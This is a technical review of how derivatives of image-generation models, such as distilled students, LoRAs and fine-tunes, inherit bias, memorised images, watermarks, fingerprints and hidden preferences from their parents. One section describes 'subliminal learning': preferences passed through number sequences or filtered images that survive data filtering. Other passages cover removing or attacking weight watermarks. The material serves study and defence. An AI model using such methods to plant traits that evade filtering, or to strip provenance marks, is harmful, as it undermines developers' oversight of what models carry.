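LCM's published total of 86.09 can't be the average of its scores for the 15 occupation groups in *BIGbench*, because it scored at least 86.37 in every group. The last column counts sex and race twice as much as age, a weighting that reproduces the published totals for the other three models. For social relations, such as doctor and patient, the published totals for all three students, but not for SDXL, are also lower than every group score they are supposed to average. LCM's overall score is therefore too low, and those of Turbo and Lightning probably are as well.

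After this correction, Turbo and LCM score only 0.4 points below SDXL on occupations. That gap is too small to count as amplification, since two later runs of Turbo on the full set of prompts gave an overall score of about 87.2, roughly 0.6 points below the published 87.8. Lightning still scores clearly lower on occupations. On sex, all three students are within half a point of SDXL, which is consistent with the lack of a clear gender shift in LCM and Lightning. Turbo and LCM do better than SDXL on age.

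The remaining evidence of amplification is mostly about race, where the students score 1.8 to 4.3 points below SDXL. A loss of variety could cause this. If a teacher already draws mostly White people and its student concentrates on the most common kind of image, the student's images will match the world's population even less. The two studies' results differ on which student changed most. Lightning has the lowest race score but no clear shift in skin tone, while Turbo has the largest shift in skin tone and the smallest fall in the race score. Race and skin tone are different measures, and a student could replace East Asian faces with White ones without changing skin tone much.

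### What counts as bias

The main difference between the two studies is what they compare a student with. Yin and colleagues use the slower model. Luo and colleagues use statistics about real people, taking sex and age within occupations from US employment data and most other proportions from world population figures. Their score for a prompt is

100 × (1 + cosine similarity between generated and real proportions) / 2

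The two measures can disagree about nurses. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026) used employment data in which about 87% of registered nurses in the United States are women. In its test, 60% of the nurses SDXL drew were women, which gives a score of 95.2 by this formula. A student that drew 87% women would score 100, but it would have shifted by 0.27 towards the stereotype relative to SDXL.

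This could explain why Turbo's sex score is nearly unchanged even though its gender bias is stronger. Stronger stereotypes lower the score for some occupations and raise it for others, so the average may hardly move. The score also drops only slightly when the images are heavily skewed. In an occupation where 60% of workers are men, a model that draws only men still scores 91.6.

The prompts and settings also differ. Luo and colleagues covered 179 occupations and had a language model add details about the surroundings and each person's expression or clothes. These details may suggest a gender or an age. They ran SDXL at a guidance of 7, while Yin and colleagues' main comparison used 5. Luo and colleagues made only 8 images per prompt but combined the results from many versions of the same description, so small samples are unlikely to explain the disagreement.

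Guidance may matter most for how often the pictures matched the sex, race or age named in the prompt. About nine in ten of the prompts name one, as in "an African nurse". SDXL matched 92.5% of the time and the students 87.3% to 89.0%, which is a real difference for anyone who switches to a student with its usual settings. But SDXL had strong guidance and the students had none. Guidance makes images follow the prompt, so the drop may not come from the students' weights alone.

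*A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) compared generated faces with US census data. FLUX.1-schnell came closest to the census data, with an average total variation distance of 0.310, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo was consistently furthest from it. These distances don't show whether the models inherited their racial mix from their teachers or acquired it in distillation.

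Studies can also compare a model's bias with that of its training data, but the result depends on which part of the data they use. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) examined gender and occupation in Stable Diffusion. The model appeared to amplify the bias in its training images, but not when the comparison included only images whose captions, like the test prompts, didn't mention gender. A claim that a model amplifies bias therefore means little unless the study states what it compared the model with.

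### Fine-tuned models and new versions

The broadest survey of public models covers fine-tuned versions as well as distilled ones. Vice and colleagues tested 103 generators on 100 random objects, with three images of each, and calculated

bias = −[ln B + ln(1 − H) + ln(1 − M)]

B is higher when the objects that appear in the pictures but not in the prompts are more evenly spread. H measures the mismatch between the objects in the prompt and those in an automatic caption of the picture. M is the share of pictures in which a classifier doesn't recognise the requested object. A higher total means more bias.

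General-purpose and photorealistic models both averaged −1.60, while art models averaged −1.16 and anime models −1.15, so Vice and colleagues conclude that artistic models are more biased. They use "bias" in an unusual sense, though, because their score doesn't measure the gender or race of the people pictured. It also can't detect a change from red cars to grey ones, because the team removed colour words from the captions. The highest score, 3.37, belongs to a generator of Minecraft character skins, which failed to produce a recognisable version of the requested object in 79% of pictures. Its makers presumably wanted it to draw skins whatever the prompt.

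The survey also does not compare derivatives with their parents. It puts SDXL in the photorealistic group and its derivative, SDXL-Turbo, in the general-purpose one, and the models ran with different samplers and image sizes. Two uploads whose names both refer to Realistic Vision 5.1 scored −1.61 and −1.15, a gap as wide as the one between general-purpose and art models. In the two clearest pairs of parent and distilled model, the score rose from −1.45 for SDXL to −1.29 for SDXL-Turbo but fell from −1.69 for Stable Diffusion 2.1 to −2.00 for SD-Turbo. With only 300 images per model and no repeat runs for comparison, neither change is good evidence that distillation affects the score.

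Vice and colleagues also report that general-purpose models have become less biased over time, but a new version isn't necessarily derived from the old one. SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium share a developer with the older Stable Diffusion models, but each had its own pretraining. Differences between these models reflect new data and designs, and don't show what happens to a model's defaults when someone fine-tunes or distils it.

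Gupta and Brown compared four such versions on 20 occupations, with 2,000 images from each. The share of men was 77.0% in Stable Diffusion 1.5, 77.3% in 2.1, 81.0% in SDXL and 70.1% in 3 Medium. They ran all four at 512 pixels, half the width that Luo and colleagues used for SDXL, which may have affected SDXL's result. So a student of SDXL starts from a different gender balance than a student of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, even if distillation changes neither balance.

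The gender balance also varied with the wording of the prompt. Gupta and Brown used five neutral phrasings, such as "a headshot of a nurse" and "a person working as a nurse". Within an occupation, the share of men typically had a standard deviation across phrasings of 9.6 percentage points in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 13.3 in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. They conclude that newer models are more sensitive to wording. But each phrasing had only 20 images. For an occupation that a model draws as 80% men, independent samples of that size would have a standard deviation of about 9 points even if the wording had no effect.

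## Which traces of the parent survive in its derivatives?

A derivative can inherit more than its parent's colours and gender balance. It may reproduce photographs that the parent memorised, or carry a watermark that the parent's maker trained into the weights. Its pictures may make it possible to identify the base model, and it may acquire a preference that is not visible in its training data. These traces are stored in different parts of a model, so training that removes one can leave another intact.

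### Memorised training images

A diffusion model has memorised a training image if it reproduces that image almost exactly. This happens most easily when the training set is small or contains many copies of the same image. A few-step student may reproduce its teacher's memorised images, especially if it turns each starting noise into nearly the same picture as its teacher, as some students do.

In *On the Memorization of Consistency Distillation for Diffusion Models*, Jiang and Zou (2026) found that students trained by consistency distillation memorised much less than their teachers. They trained the teachers on small parts of two standard image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, so that the teachers would memorise. They then distilled each teacher into a one-step student and compared both models' images with the training set using SSCD, a network that detects copied pictures. They counted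 an image as memorised if its SSCD similarity to a training image exceeded 0.6.

| Training set | Teacher's images memorised | Student's images memorised |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 3,000 images | 21.7% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 6,000 images | 17.7% | 0.4% |
| ImageNet, 5,000 images | 17.4% | 2.7% |
| ImageNet, 10,000 images | 18.6% | 1.7% |

A stricter measure counts a generated image as memorised only if its pixel distance to the nearest training image is less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. By that measure, 3.7% to 5.9% of the CIFAR-10 teachers' images were memorised, compared with at most 0.02% of the students'. The students' FID was close to their teachers' (17.7 against 16.9 for the smaller ImageNet set), so worse image quality alone doesn't explain the drop.

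Large models tend to memorise the few pictures repeated in their training data. To imitate this, Jiang and Zou repeated 100 CIFAR-10 images from two classes five times each and included the others once. The teacher copied training images in 74.5% of its pictures of those two classes, and the student did so in 33.5%. In a similar test on ImageNet, the share fell from 7.4% for the teacher to zero for the student. A developer therefore can't rely on distillation to remove a heavily repeated photograph.

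The evidence for distribution matching is weaker. By the pixel measure, 3.9% of a DMD student's images were memorised, against 26.6% of its teacher's. However, the student's FID was far worse (46.9 against 14.3), and the pixel measure doesn't count badly distorted copies. Jiang and Zou cleaned up the student's images with a pretrained diffusion model, which lowered FID to 15.6 and memorisation to 0.55%, but the cleaned images come partly from that second model, so they are poor evidence of what the student itself retained.

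To explain their main result, Jiang and Zou analyse a simplified network that passes its input through fixed random weights and trains only the layer after them:

f(x) = B h(x) / √p

Here h(x) is a list of p random features and B holds the trained weights. Training changes the weights faster in directions where the loss has higher curvature. In ordinary diffusion training, curvature is high in directions that many images share and low in directions that matter for only a few. A teacher therefore learns general structure first and memorises individual images later.

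The consistency loss compares the student's outputs at two neighbouring points on the teacher's path, so its curvature depends on how much the features change between them:

U = average of Δh Δhᵀ

Jiang and Zou show that, for very small steps, U consists of a small curvature that is equal in all directions, plus a structured part. In their numerical example, only about 1% of the positive curvature in the structured part fell on directions linked to memorisation, so distillation hardly trains those directions.

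This argument applies to a student that starts from random weights, but the students in the experiments started from their teachers' weights. If distillation hardly changes the memorisation directions, such a student should keep what its teacher stored there. The theory doesn't yet explain the large reduction in memorisation that the experiments show in these small models.

The study includes one text-to-image model, Stable Diffusion 1.5. Jiang and Zou fine-tuned it on 200 captioned images, with ten copies of each, mixed with three to five times as many other images. They then distilled the fine-tuned model into a four-step LCM student. Average similarity to the training images fell slightly, from 0.36 to 0.34 in one mixture and from 0.30 to 0.27 in another, and the students' images matched their prompts a little less well.

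Even these teachers had memorised very little by the 0.6 threshold. At least 95% of their images scored below 0.55, and in one mixture none reached 0.6. The test therefore can't show whether distillation removes memorised images from a text-to-image model. It also doesn't cover larger models such as SDXL and FLUX, or photographs that a base model memorised in its original training.

### Watermarks in the generator and the decoder

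A watermark is a faint pattern that people can't see but a matching network can detect. Companies often add one to the finished picture, but anyone who runs an open model can delete the code that does this. In *Learning to Watermark in the Latent Space of Generative Models*, Rebuffi, Tran and colleagues (2026) instead train the mark into the weights of either the generator, which removes the noise, or the decoder, which turns the generator's compressed output into pixels.

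They start with two helper networks. One hides a 64-bit message m in a compressed image z,

z_marked = z + ε × W(z, m)

where W is the helper network's output and ε sets the strength of the mark. The other reads the message from the finished picture, even after cropping or compression. The team then fine-tunes the generator on marked images, or trains the decoder to turn unmarked compressed images into marked pictures. Averaged over a range of edits to the pictures, the reader recovered 94.8% of the bits from a marked diffusion generator and 96.8% from a marked decoder. Guessing would give 50%.

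The team tested whether the mark in the generator lasts by training LoRAs on 50 unmarked images of a single ImageNet class for 2,500 steps. They also tested an autoregressive generator, which builds an image piece by piece. The table gives the share of bits that the mark reader recovered afterwards.

| Marked generator | Learning rate 0.00001 | Learning rate 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | 0.82 | 0.70 |
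| Autoregressive | 0.76 | 0.65 |

The mark weakens but doesn't disappear. A score of 0.82 means that about 52 of the 64 bits match, and 0.70 means that about 45 do. If the bits read from an unmarked picture behaved like coin tosses, at least 52 would match by chance in about one picture in four million, and at least 45 in about one in 1,300. The weaker mark might still support a claim about one suspect picture, but a website that used it to screen millions of uploads would get thousands of false alarms. These generators take an ImageNet category instead of a written prompt, so the test only approximates what users do with SDXL or FLUX.

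A LoRA on the generator can't weaken a watermark in the decoder, because it doesn't change the decoder's weights. But a user can remove that watermark completely by swapping in an unmarked decoder. Rebuffi and colleagues therefore recommend marking the generator if an unmarked decoder is already public, and the decoder if people will often update the generator.

The generator adds its mark late in the process. When the unmarked model ran the early steps and the marked model ran only the last few, the reader still recovered most of the message. A hybrid in which another model runs only the first step should therefore keep the mark. Adding a second watermark to the finished pictures, as a company that sells a derivative might, does more harm, and the reader then recovers 7 to 8 percentage points fewer bits of the diffusion generator's mark.

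### A certified ownership mark

A model's owner may only need to prove that another model came from theirs, which doesn't require a mark in every picture. In *Cert-LAS*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) built a mark for this purpose for Stable Diffusion 1.4. They trained the model so that its pictures of cats and dogs look normal but mislead a classifier, a frozen copy of Stable Diffusion that the owner keeps private. To check a suspect model, a trusted authority adds random noise to its weights many times, generates pictures, and counts how often the classifier gives the label the owner chose. If the count is significantly higher than for an unmarked model, the authority concludes that the suspect came from the marked one.

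The noise makes it possible to prove that the mark withstands certain changes. Suppose the marked model's pictures reach some required success rate with probability P when the weights are noisy. If someone then changes the weights by an amount R, measured relative to the basic noise level in each layer, that probability can't fall below

Φ(Φ⁻¹(P) − R/k)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and k scales the noise. With P = 0.99 and R/k = 1, the probability stays at or above 0.91. The full certificate combines several bounds of this kind. At k = 1, it covered changes up to R = 1.48. With equal noise in every layer, it covered only 0.81, so Qi and colleagues put more noise in the layers that fine-tuning changes most.

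The certificate covers any change to the weights within that radius, including a deliberate attack. It doesn't necessarily cover fine-tuning with LoRA or DreamBooth, because the proof doesn't guarantee that training stays within the radius. Qi and colleagues tested both methods separately, on their own mark and on two older ones, WatermarkDM and SleeperMark. The table shows how often each test found the mark, at a false alarm rate of one in a million.

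| Change to the marked model | WatermarkDM | SleeperMark | Cert-LAS without noise | Cert-LAS with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 640, 2,000 steps | 0% | 98.8% | 99.6% | 100% |
| DreamBooth, 1,000 steps | 20.9% | 98.8% | 99.9% | 100% |
| All weights, art images, 2,000 steps | 0% | 98.8% | 98.7% | 99.1% |
| Deliberate attack, size 0.4 | 0% | 86.1% | 0% | 100% |
| Deliberate attack, size 0.8 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 96.5% |

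SleeperMark has no certificate but survived ordinary fine-tuning almost as well as Cert-LAS. Cert-LAS holds up better when someone deliberately tries to erase the watermark, but this advantage depends on adding noise during the check.

### Recognising the family from its pictures

Cert-LAS requires a copy of the suspect model's weights, which a company that sells images through an online service may not hand over. CSF, the method Lee and colleagues tested, recognises a model's ancestry from its images alone. It also works on models that nobody marked in advance, because it relies on how a model fills in details that the prompt leaves open.

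Each CSF prompt combines a broad category, such as animals, with a vague quality, such as "dangerous", and a fixed setting that keeps one clear object in view. The method then works as follows:

1. CLIP gives each of the suspect model's 30 pictures for the prompt a list of probabilities over possible species.
2. The software measures how far these 30 lists are from the lists for each of six base models. It uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the least movement needed to turn one set into the other.
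3. The closest base model wins that prompt.
4. After 42 prompts, each base model gets a score of (wins + 1) / (prompts + 2).

The extra 1 and 2 come from assuming at the start that every success rate is equally likely. Lee and colleagues accept a base model as the source if the 95% interval for its success rate lies above 0.5. For all 13 variants, the right family passed this test. The published scores correspond to the following numbers of wins, where guessing would give about 7 of 42.

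| Type of variant | Prompts won by the right base model |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Kandinsky-Naruto 42 of 42, SD2.1-LAION-Art 42 of 42 |
| LoRA | FLUX LoRA 40 of 42, Kandinsky-Pokemon 33 of 39 |
| Preference training (DPO) | SDXL-DPO 42 of 42, SD2.1-DPO 42 of 42 |
| Step distillation | FLUX Turbo-Alpha 42 of 42, SDXL-Lightning 37 of 42 |
| Replaced decoder | SD3-VAE-Anime 42 of 42 |
| Retraining on photorealistic images | SD3-Reality-Mix 30 of 42 |
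| Merging and DPO | SD1.5-DreamShaper 28 of 42 |
| Earlier versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Version 1.4 42 of 42, version 1.2 36 of 42 |

The family was still easy to recognise after preference training, and hardest to recognise after merging and heavy retraining. DreamShaper only just passed, and its interval may be too narrow because the calculation treats the prompts as independent, although many share a category. The last row doesn't test inheritance, since earlier versions of a model aren't its derivatives.

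A win means only that the suspect is closer to its own base than to the other five. SDXL-DPO could have drifted a long way from SDXL and still be closer to it than to FLUX or Kandinsky. CSF can therefore identify a parent without showing that the derivative behaves like it. All 19 models in the test belonged to the six families, so the test didn't measure how often CSF would wrongly link an unrelated model to one of them, which would matter a great deal in a licensing dispute.

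Lee and colleagues argue that the fingerprint lasts because such unusual combinations hardly ever occur in fine-tuning data, so training does little to change the model's response to them. They compare this with watermarks that respond only to a rare secret phrase. Plain prompts did work less well, and the method mistook DreamShaper for a Kandinsky model when using them. But rarity alone doesn't guarantee that a trace lasts, since fine-tuning removed WatermarkDM, which also responds to a secret phrase.

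People can also recognise a derivative's base model. Lee and colleagues asked 50 participants to match a fine-tuned model's pictures to one of three possible base models, ignoring style. The participants chose correctly 71% of the time with CSF prompts and 18% with ordinary ones. Guessing would give 33%, so the pictures from ordinary prompts seem to have misled them, perhaps because a derivative's style can resemble that of a different base model.

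In a small test, removing a concept from a model didn't hide which base model it came from. After the team used UCE to erase animals from Stable Diffusion 1.5, tests with animal prompts still identified the correct base. The paper mentions nine such prompts, but its scores are consistent with only five, all of them correct.

### Preferences hidden in training data

The remaining kind of trace can pass through training data with no visible connection to it. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le et al., 2025) described this effect in language models. A teacher model that tended to name owls when asked for its favourite animal generated sequences of numbers. A student model trained on those numbers then named owls more often too.

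A short calculation shows why this can happen when both models come from the same base. Let the base weights be W₀ and the teacher's weights W₀ + Δ, where Δ is small and includes the preference. On any training input, the teacher's output differs from the base model's by about JΔ, where J describes how the output changes with the weights. A student that starts at W₀ and takes one step towards the teacher's output changes its weights by ηJᵀJΔ. The dot product of this step with Δ is

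η ‖JΔ‖²

which is never negative. Copying the teacher on numbers therefore tends to pull the student's weights towards the teacher's, and some of the preference can come along. A student with a different base has no such link to Δ. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), models from the Qwen family trained on numbers from OLMo, a different family, and the reverse. Neither picked up the other's favourite animals. The rate for cats went from 2.0% to 1.2% in Qwen and from 1.5% to 1.7% in OLMo.

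The strength of the effect varies even when the models share a base. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a 40.4% preference for pandas, compared with 30.5% in a control student, while preferences for lions and dolphins rose by less than 6 points. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), the effect tends to weaken or disappear if the model's general instructions differ between training and testing. All these experiments used models that produce text.

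### From numbers to pictures

*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues at MIT, November 2026) showed that a preference acquired from numbers can reach generated images. The image generator Qwen-Image 2.1 uses Qwen3-VL, a language model that also reads images, as its text encoder. The team told a copy of Qwen3-VL to love cats, for example, and had it write 100,000 number sequences. They then trained a LoRA student on these sequences and installed it as Qwen-Image's text encoder, leaving the rest of the generator unchanged.

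| Student's trait | Prompt | Change in images showing the trait, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | "My favorite cute creature." | +8.9 | 3.7 to 14.6 |
| Owl | "A creature of the night." | +7.9 | 2.1 to 15.2 |
| Leopard | "A spotted animal." | +9.4 | 2.6 to 16.7 |
| Colours | 9 prompts, such as "A rose." | +0.6 | 0.1 to 1.6 |
| Art styles | 16 scenes, such as "A garden." | +0.8 | 0.0 to 2.0 |

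Animals appeared more often in the students' pictures, but colours and art styles hardly changed, even though the students had picked up their teacher's colour preference. Those trained by a teacher that preferred crimson named it as their favourite in 65% of their written answers.

Amjith and colleagues traced the difference to how the generator uses the encoded prompt. Training on numbers seems to add nearly the same shift to every word. The team measured how the encoding of "A dress." changes when the prompt becomes "A crimson dress." Adding that change to the word "dress" alone produced a crimson dress, but spreading it over the whole prompt produced little of the colour. Art styles depended mainly on the word "picture". Spreading a change over the whole prompt was enough to produce a cat or an owl.

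Students inherited the teacher's topic more reliably than its attitude. When the teacher hated cats, its students' share of cat pictures still rose by 7.8 points on prompts about a loved animal and by 15.1 points on prompts about a hated one. When the teacher loved cats, the share rose by 16.5 and 25.2 points, respectively.

This route involves only the text encoder. It matters for a derivative whose maker has replaced or retrained the encoder, but it isn't evidence that one image generator can pass a hidden preference to another.

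*Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a direct test of inheritance between image generators, run by an AI system of the same name that proposes and runs experiments on other AI models. The system used a LoRA to make Qwen-Image favour bananas, leaving the text encoder unchanged, and had this teacher make pictures from prompts about fruit. A language model then removed every picture that contained a banana, and about half of the remaining pictures showed apples. Mechanist fine-tuned a fresh copy of Qwen-Image on the filtered set and asked it to draw its favourite fruit.

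The student drew bananas 25.6% of the time, compared with 2.5% for the original model and 2.1% for a control student trained on an ordinary teacher's pictures. Both student figures are averages of three training runs. Training on generated fruit pictures, then, doesn't by itself make bananas more common. A developer who trains one derivative on another's pictures can't assume that deleting the unwanted images will keep the preference out of the new model.

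It is less clear that the signal was hidden. Unlike number sequences, pictures of fruit are closely related to bananas. The filter could have missed a banana at the edge of a picture, or the teacher's other fruit could have been yellower or more curved than usual. Training a generator with a different base on the same pictures would help settle this, because visible clues should affect that generator too, whereas a hidden signal of the kind seen in language models should not.

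## Can a derivative be judged from its parent and its weight changes?

Researchers can predict only some of the differences between a derivative and its parent from the weights alone. The parent's weights and the changes made to them determine everything the derivative can generate, so in principle the two models could be compared without generating images. But the effects of a change pass through many layers and sampling steps, which makes them hard to predict. Researchers can usually tell what a LoRA was trained to generate, but they know much less about what else it changes.

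### Reading a LoRA as data

All LoRAs of the same rank for the same layers of one base model have the same shape, so a collection of them can be arranged as a table with one row per LoRA. A researcher can then train a small network to predict a property of each LoRA from its row. The rows can be fairly short. A rank-1 face LoRA for a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 99,648 weights, about as many numbers as in a colour image of 182 by 182 pixels.

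The trouble is that one update can appear as many different rows. A LoRA changes a layer by adding the product BA, and different pairs of matrices can have the same product. If B is a column containing 2 and 4, and A is a row containing 3 and 5, then halving B and doubling A leaves BA unchanged. More generally, for any invertible r by r matrix G, where r is the rank,

(BG)(G⁻¹A) = BA

Two files can therefore look unrelated and still produce identical images.

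Putterman, Lim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning on LoRAs*, showed how much this matters. They used DreamBooth to train 3,900 LoRAs for Stable Diffusion 1.4, each on 21 photographs of one celebrity. They then trained networks to predict five attributes of the celebrity, such as facial hair, and each LoRA's average CLIP score on 33 fixed prompts. In the table, always guessing the average CLIP score would give an error of about 1.

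| What the network reads | Error on CLIP score | Attributes predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| B and A as stored | 0.988 | 72.4% |
| Only the strengths of the update's parts | 0.148 | 77.3% |
| The product BA | 0.169 | 89.1% |
| B and A, with a network designed to ignore G | 0.111 | 91.3% |

The strengths are the numbers σᵢ in BA = Σ σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ, the decomposition used earlier to find intruder dimensions. Without the directions uᵢ and vᵢ, the strengths are nearly enough to predict the CLIP score, but they predict the celebrity's face poorly. What a LoRA draws seems to depend mostly on the directions.

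*W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) converts every update into this decomposition before training the predictor, so that all versions of the same LoRA look alike. Multiplying out BA and decomposing the product took 73 milliseconds in the paper's test. Factoring B and A separately first cut the time to 0.8 milliseconds, because it left only an r by r matrix to decompose.

They tested the method on 10,177 face LoRAs with 40 attributes each. Given one LoRA with an attribute and one without it, the predictor ranked them correctly 89.6% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. Putterman and colleagues' network did almost as well, at 89.5%. The difference was larger on 11,788 LoRAs that each learned a single photograph of a bird, where the new method scored 73.7% and Putterman's network 69.8%. A predictor trained on LoRAs for Stable Diffusion 1.4 also worked on LoRAs for version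 1.5, but those two models are closely related.

Artistic style also leaves a clear pattern in the weights. *A LoRA is Worth a Thousand Pictures* (Liu, Takikawa and Jacobson, 2024) tested whether 3,360 LoRAs trained on paintings by 140 artists could be grouped by artist using their weights. The groupings were scored with the adjusted Rand index, which is 100% for a perfect match and about 0% for random groups. The score was 96.5% for the feed-forward layers, which process each position in the image separately, and 67.3% for the cross-attention layers.

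Those LoRAs all had the same rank and training settings, unlike the ones on public sites. Even a change from 15 training images to 3 shifted the weights enough to need a correction. Africa and colleagues deliberately varied the settings. They wanted to screen LoRAs for child abuse material without generating any, so they developed the method on 957 harmless LoRAs covering seven kinds of subject, including faces, birds and textures. They kept only the strongest output direction, u₁, from each layer's update. A simple classifier recognised the kind of subject with a score of 0.976, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Classifiers could not recover the LoRA's rank, learning rate or optimiser from the same directions.

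*Adapters as Data* (Grävinghoff, Wehmeyer and colleagues, 2026) went further and generated new LoRAs. The team trained an autoencoder, a network that converts its input into another representation and back, on about 5,700 face LoRAs. Decoding new points in the learned space produced LoRAs for new people, and moving a point in a suitable direction gradually made the person bald. Both operations also work directly on the weights, but the learned space was more tolerant of error. Random noise equal to 0.75 of the natural spread turned most of the faces into meaningless texture when added to the weights, but left them recognisable when added in the learned space. This may be partly because the decoder had seen only face LoRAs, and so tends to turn any input into one.

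### Do the weights predict side effects?

None of these predictors takes a prompt as input, so they can predict that a LoRA draws a bearded man, but not that it will change the colours of cars and leave images of nurses unchanged. Grävinghoff and colleagues rendered their LoRAs with a fixed prompt, and Han and colleagues predicted performance only for LoRAs on a language model.

The CLIP score in *Learning on LoRAs* comes closest to measuring side effects. Thirty of the 33 prompts, such as "toy cars", "a volcano" and "two wine bottles", came from a general collection and had little to do with the celebrity. A low score therefore usually meant that the LoRA had damaged the model's response to unrelated prompts. The best predictor explained about 88% of the variation in these scores.

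This score is still coarse. The team made one image per prompt with one fixed seed, so it doesn't measure variety. Like the other averages and CLIP scores, it could miss a shift in colour or severe damage to one prompt. The learning rates varied thirtyfold, and a high rate tends to produce a large update that harms everything. Since the strengths alone predicted the score almost as well as the whole update, the network may mainly have learned to recognise LoRAs whose training went too far. That would help a website filter thousands of uploads, but a user couldn't use it to work out which prompts to avoid.

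A simplified LoRA from Africa and colleagues' paper helps to explain what is missing. They write the update to one layer as γwaᵀ. For an input u, it adds

γ (a · u) w

to the layer's output. Here w is what the LoRA adds, a determines which inputs trigger it, and γ is its strength. Their classifier uses only w, because someone could disguise a LoRA by changing its strength or its trigger word. But the side effect on a prompt about cars depends on all three, and on the inputs u that this prompt produces in each layer. To get those inputs, one has to run the base model. Later layers may then amplify the change or cancel it.

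The weights do limit the change in a single layer's output to the largest strength σ₁ times the length of the input. But these limits multiply from layer to layer, so a limit for the finished picture would probably be far too loose to be useful.

### Attaching a LoRA to a distilled model

Users often combine changes that nobody has tested together, such as a style LoRA made for SDXL and a four-step student of SDXL. If distillation changed a layer's weights W by D and the LoRA adds BA, the combined weights are W + D + BA. For the same input v, the LoRA still adds BAv to the layer's output. But distillation changed other layers too, so this layer receives different inputs and later layers process its output differently. The LoRA also acts at a few noise levels instead of dozens. In Gandikota and Bau's tests, SDXL's adapters still worked on its few-step students, though some had a weaker or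 stronger effect than on SDXL.

*Zero-Shot Adaptation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning in Diffusion Models* (Farhadzadeh, Das and colleagues, 2025) introduces ProLoRA, a method meant to improve such transfers without new training. ProLoRA first finds the layers of the parent and target models whose weights use similar directions. It splits each LoRA update into a part inside the directions the parent's layer uses and a part outside them, then projects each part onto the corresponding directions in the target model.

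In one test, LoRAs for the DreamBooth subjects were moved from SDXL to SSD-1B, a smaller model distilled from it. Likeness to the subject was 0.352 with no LoRA and 0.539 with a LoRA trained on SSD-1B itself. Copying SDXL's LoRA into the best-matching layers raised likeness to 0.475, about two-thirds of the gain from training on SSD-1B. Transferring the LoRA with ProLoRA raised it to 0.501, about four-fifths of the gain, but the images matched their prompts slightly less well than those from plain copying (0.287 against 0.300).

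SSD-1B has fewer layers than SDXL but doesn't take fewer steps. The team also tested a four-step model, SDXL's LCM student, by using ProLoRA to transfer an origami-style LoRA to it from SDXL. The images from the two models resembled each other about as much with the LoRA as without it, which is a good sign. But the LoRA reduced variety more on the student. The average difference between images fell by about 3% on SDXL (from 0.358 to 0.346) and by about 18% on the student (from 0.375 to 0.307). The paper gives no margins of error, and the team didn't test a plain copy of the LoRA for comparison, so the extra loss could come from the student, from ProLoRA or partly from chance. Whatever the cause, a user who had measured variety only on SDXL would not have expected the larger loss on the student.

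The results were worse for video. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *DART*, took six LoRAs made for the 40-step video model Wan2.2, for effects such as animation styles and camera movements, and attached them to its four-step student. They made 88 videos with each and measured how much of the effect survived:

recovery = (student with LoRA − student without) / (original with LoRA − original without)

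Each term is an average score for the style or movement the LoRA is meant to produce. A recovery of 1 means the full effect survived, 0 means none of it did, and a negative value means the LoRA pushed the student's videos away from the intended effect.

Recovery ranged from −1.27 to 0.34 and averaged −0.46. The team's measure of mismatch between the two models' weights varied by less than 1% across the six LoRAs, which is too little to predict recovery. Another property of the weights might still predict it.

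*Exploring Data-Free LoRA Transferability for Video Diffusion Models* (2026) presents CASA, an earlier method that relies on the weights alone. CASA finds the directions the student uses most. It limits the LoRA where the LoRA would reinforce distillation's changes in those directions, and restores it in full elsewhere. In the DART team's tests, CASA did worse than simply attaching the LoRA on the Wan2.2 student, with an average recovery of −0.61, but better on two other students.

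DART also measures how the LoRA behaves:

1. It rotates the LoRA's directions to fit the student's weights.
2. It splits the result into simple parts, 32 in the main experiment.
3. It adds and subtracts a little of each part in a close approximation of the student, at the noise levels the student uses, and records how the output changes.
4. It chooses a strength for each part so that the combined change resembles the LoRA's effect in the original model.

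In step 4, it finds the list of strengths s that minimises

‖Ms − d‖² + λ‖s − 1‖²

M contains the measured responses, and d contains the desired ones. The last term keeps each strength near 1 unless the measurements support changing it. The first conversion takes nearly four hours, and each further LoRA for the same pair of models takes about two.

Average recovery rose to 0.13, which is still low. Three LoRAs recovered 28% to 54% of their effect. For the other three, DART set every strength close to zero, so their recovery should also be close to zero. But the published average implies about −0.18 for these three, so the measure may have an error as large as the overall result. Attaching all the LoRAs at 75% strength, with no other change, gave a recovery of 0.12. DART's advantage over this was clearer in video quality (0.923 against 0.901), but most of its quality gain over attaching the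 LoRAs at full strength came from one LoRA.

These video results show that testing a LoRA on the original model, and the student without it, isn't enough to know how the LoRA and student will work together. Image LoRAs may not fail as often on few-step image models.

### How many images an audit needs

Someone who wants to know whether a derivative has drifted therefore has to generate images, and the number depends mainly on the size of the change they want to detect. Suppose a share p₁ of the parent's cars are red and a share p₂ of the derivative's, and let p̄ be the average of the two. The number of images needed from each model is about

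n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

The factor 1.96 sets the false alarm rate at 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change. In the table, the parent makes 30% of its cars red.

| Red cars in the derivative | Images from each model | Images from the derivative if the parent's share is already known |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 93 | 44 |
| 40% | 356 | 172 |
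| 35% | about 1,375 | about 675 |

Detecting a change half as large takes roughly four times as many images. These figures are for one prompt and one colour. An audit of 48 objects and 11 colours makes 528 comparisons, and at a 5% false alarm rate about 26 of them would look like drift even if nothing had changed. A standard correction divides the 5% by 528, which raises the factor 1.96 to about 3.9 and the 93 images to about 270. All 48 objects would then need roughly 13,000 images per model, close to the number in *DefaultShift*. At about four cents an image, the price the CSF team gave, each model would cost around $500 to audit.

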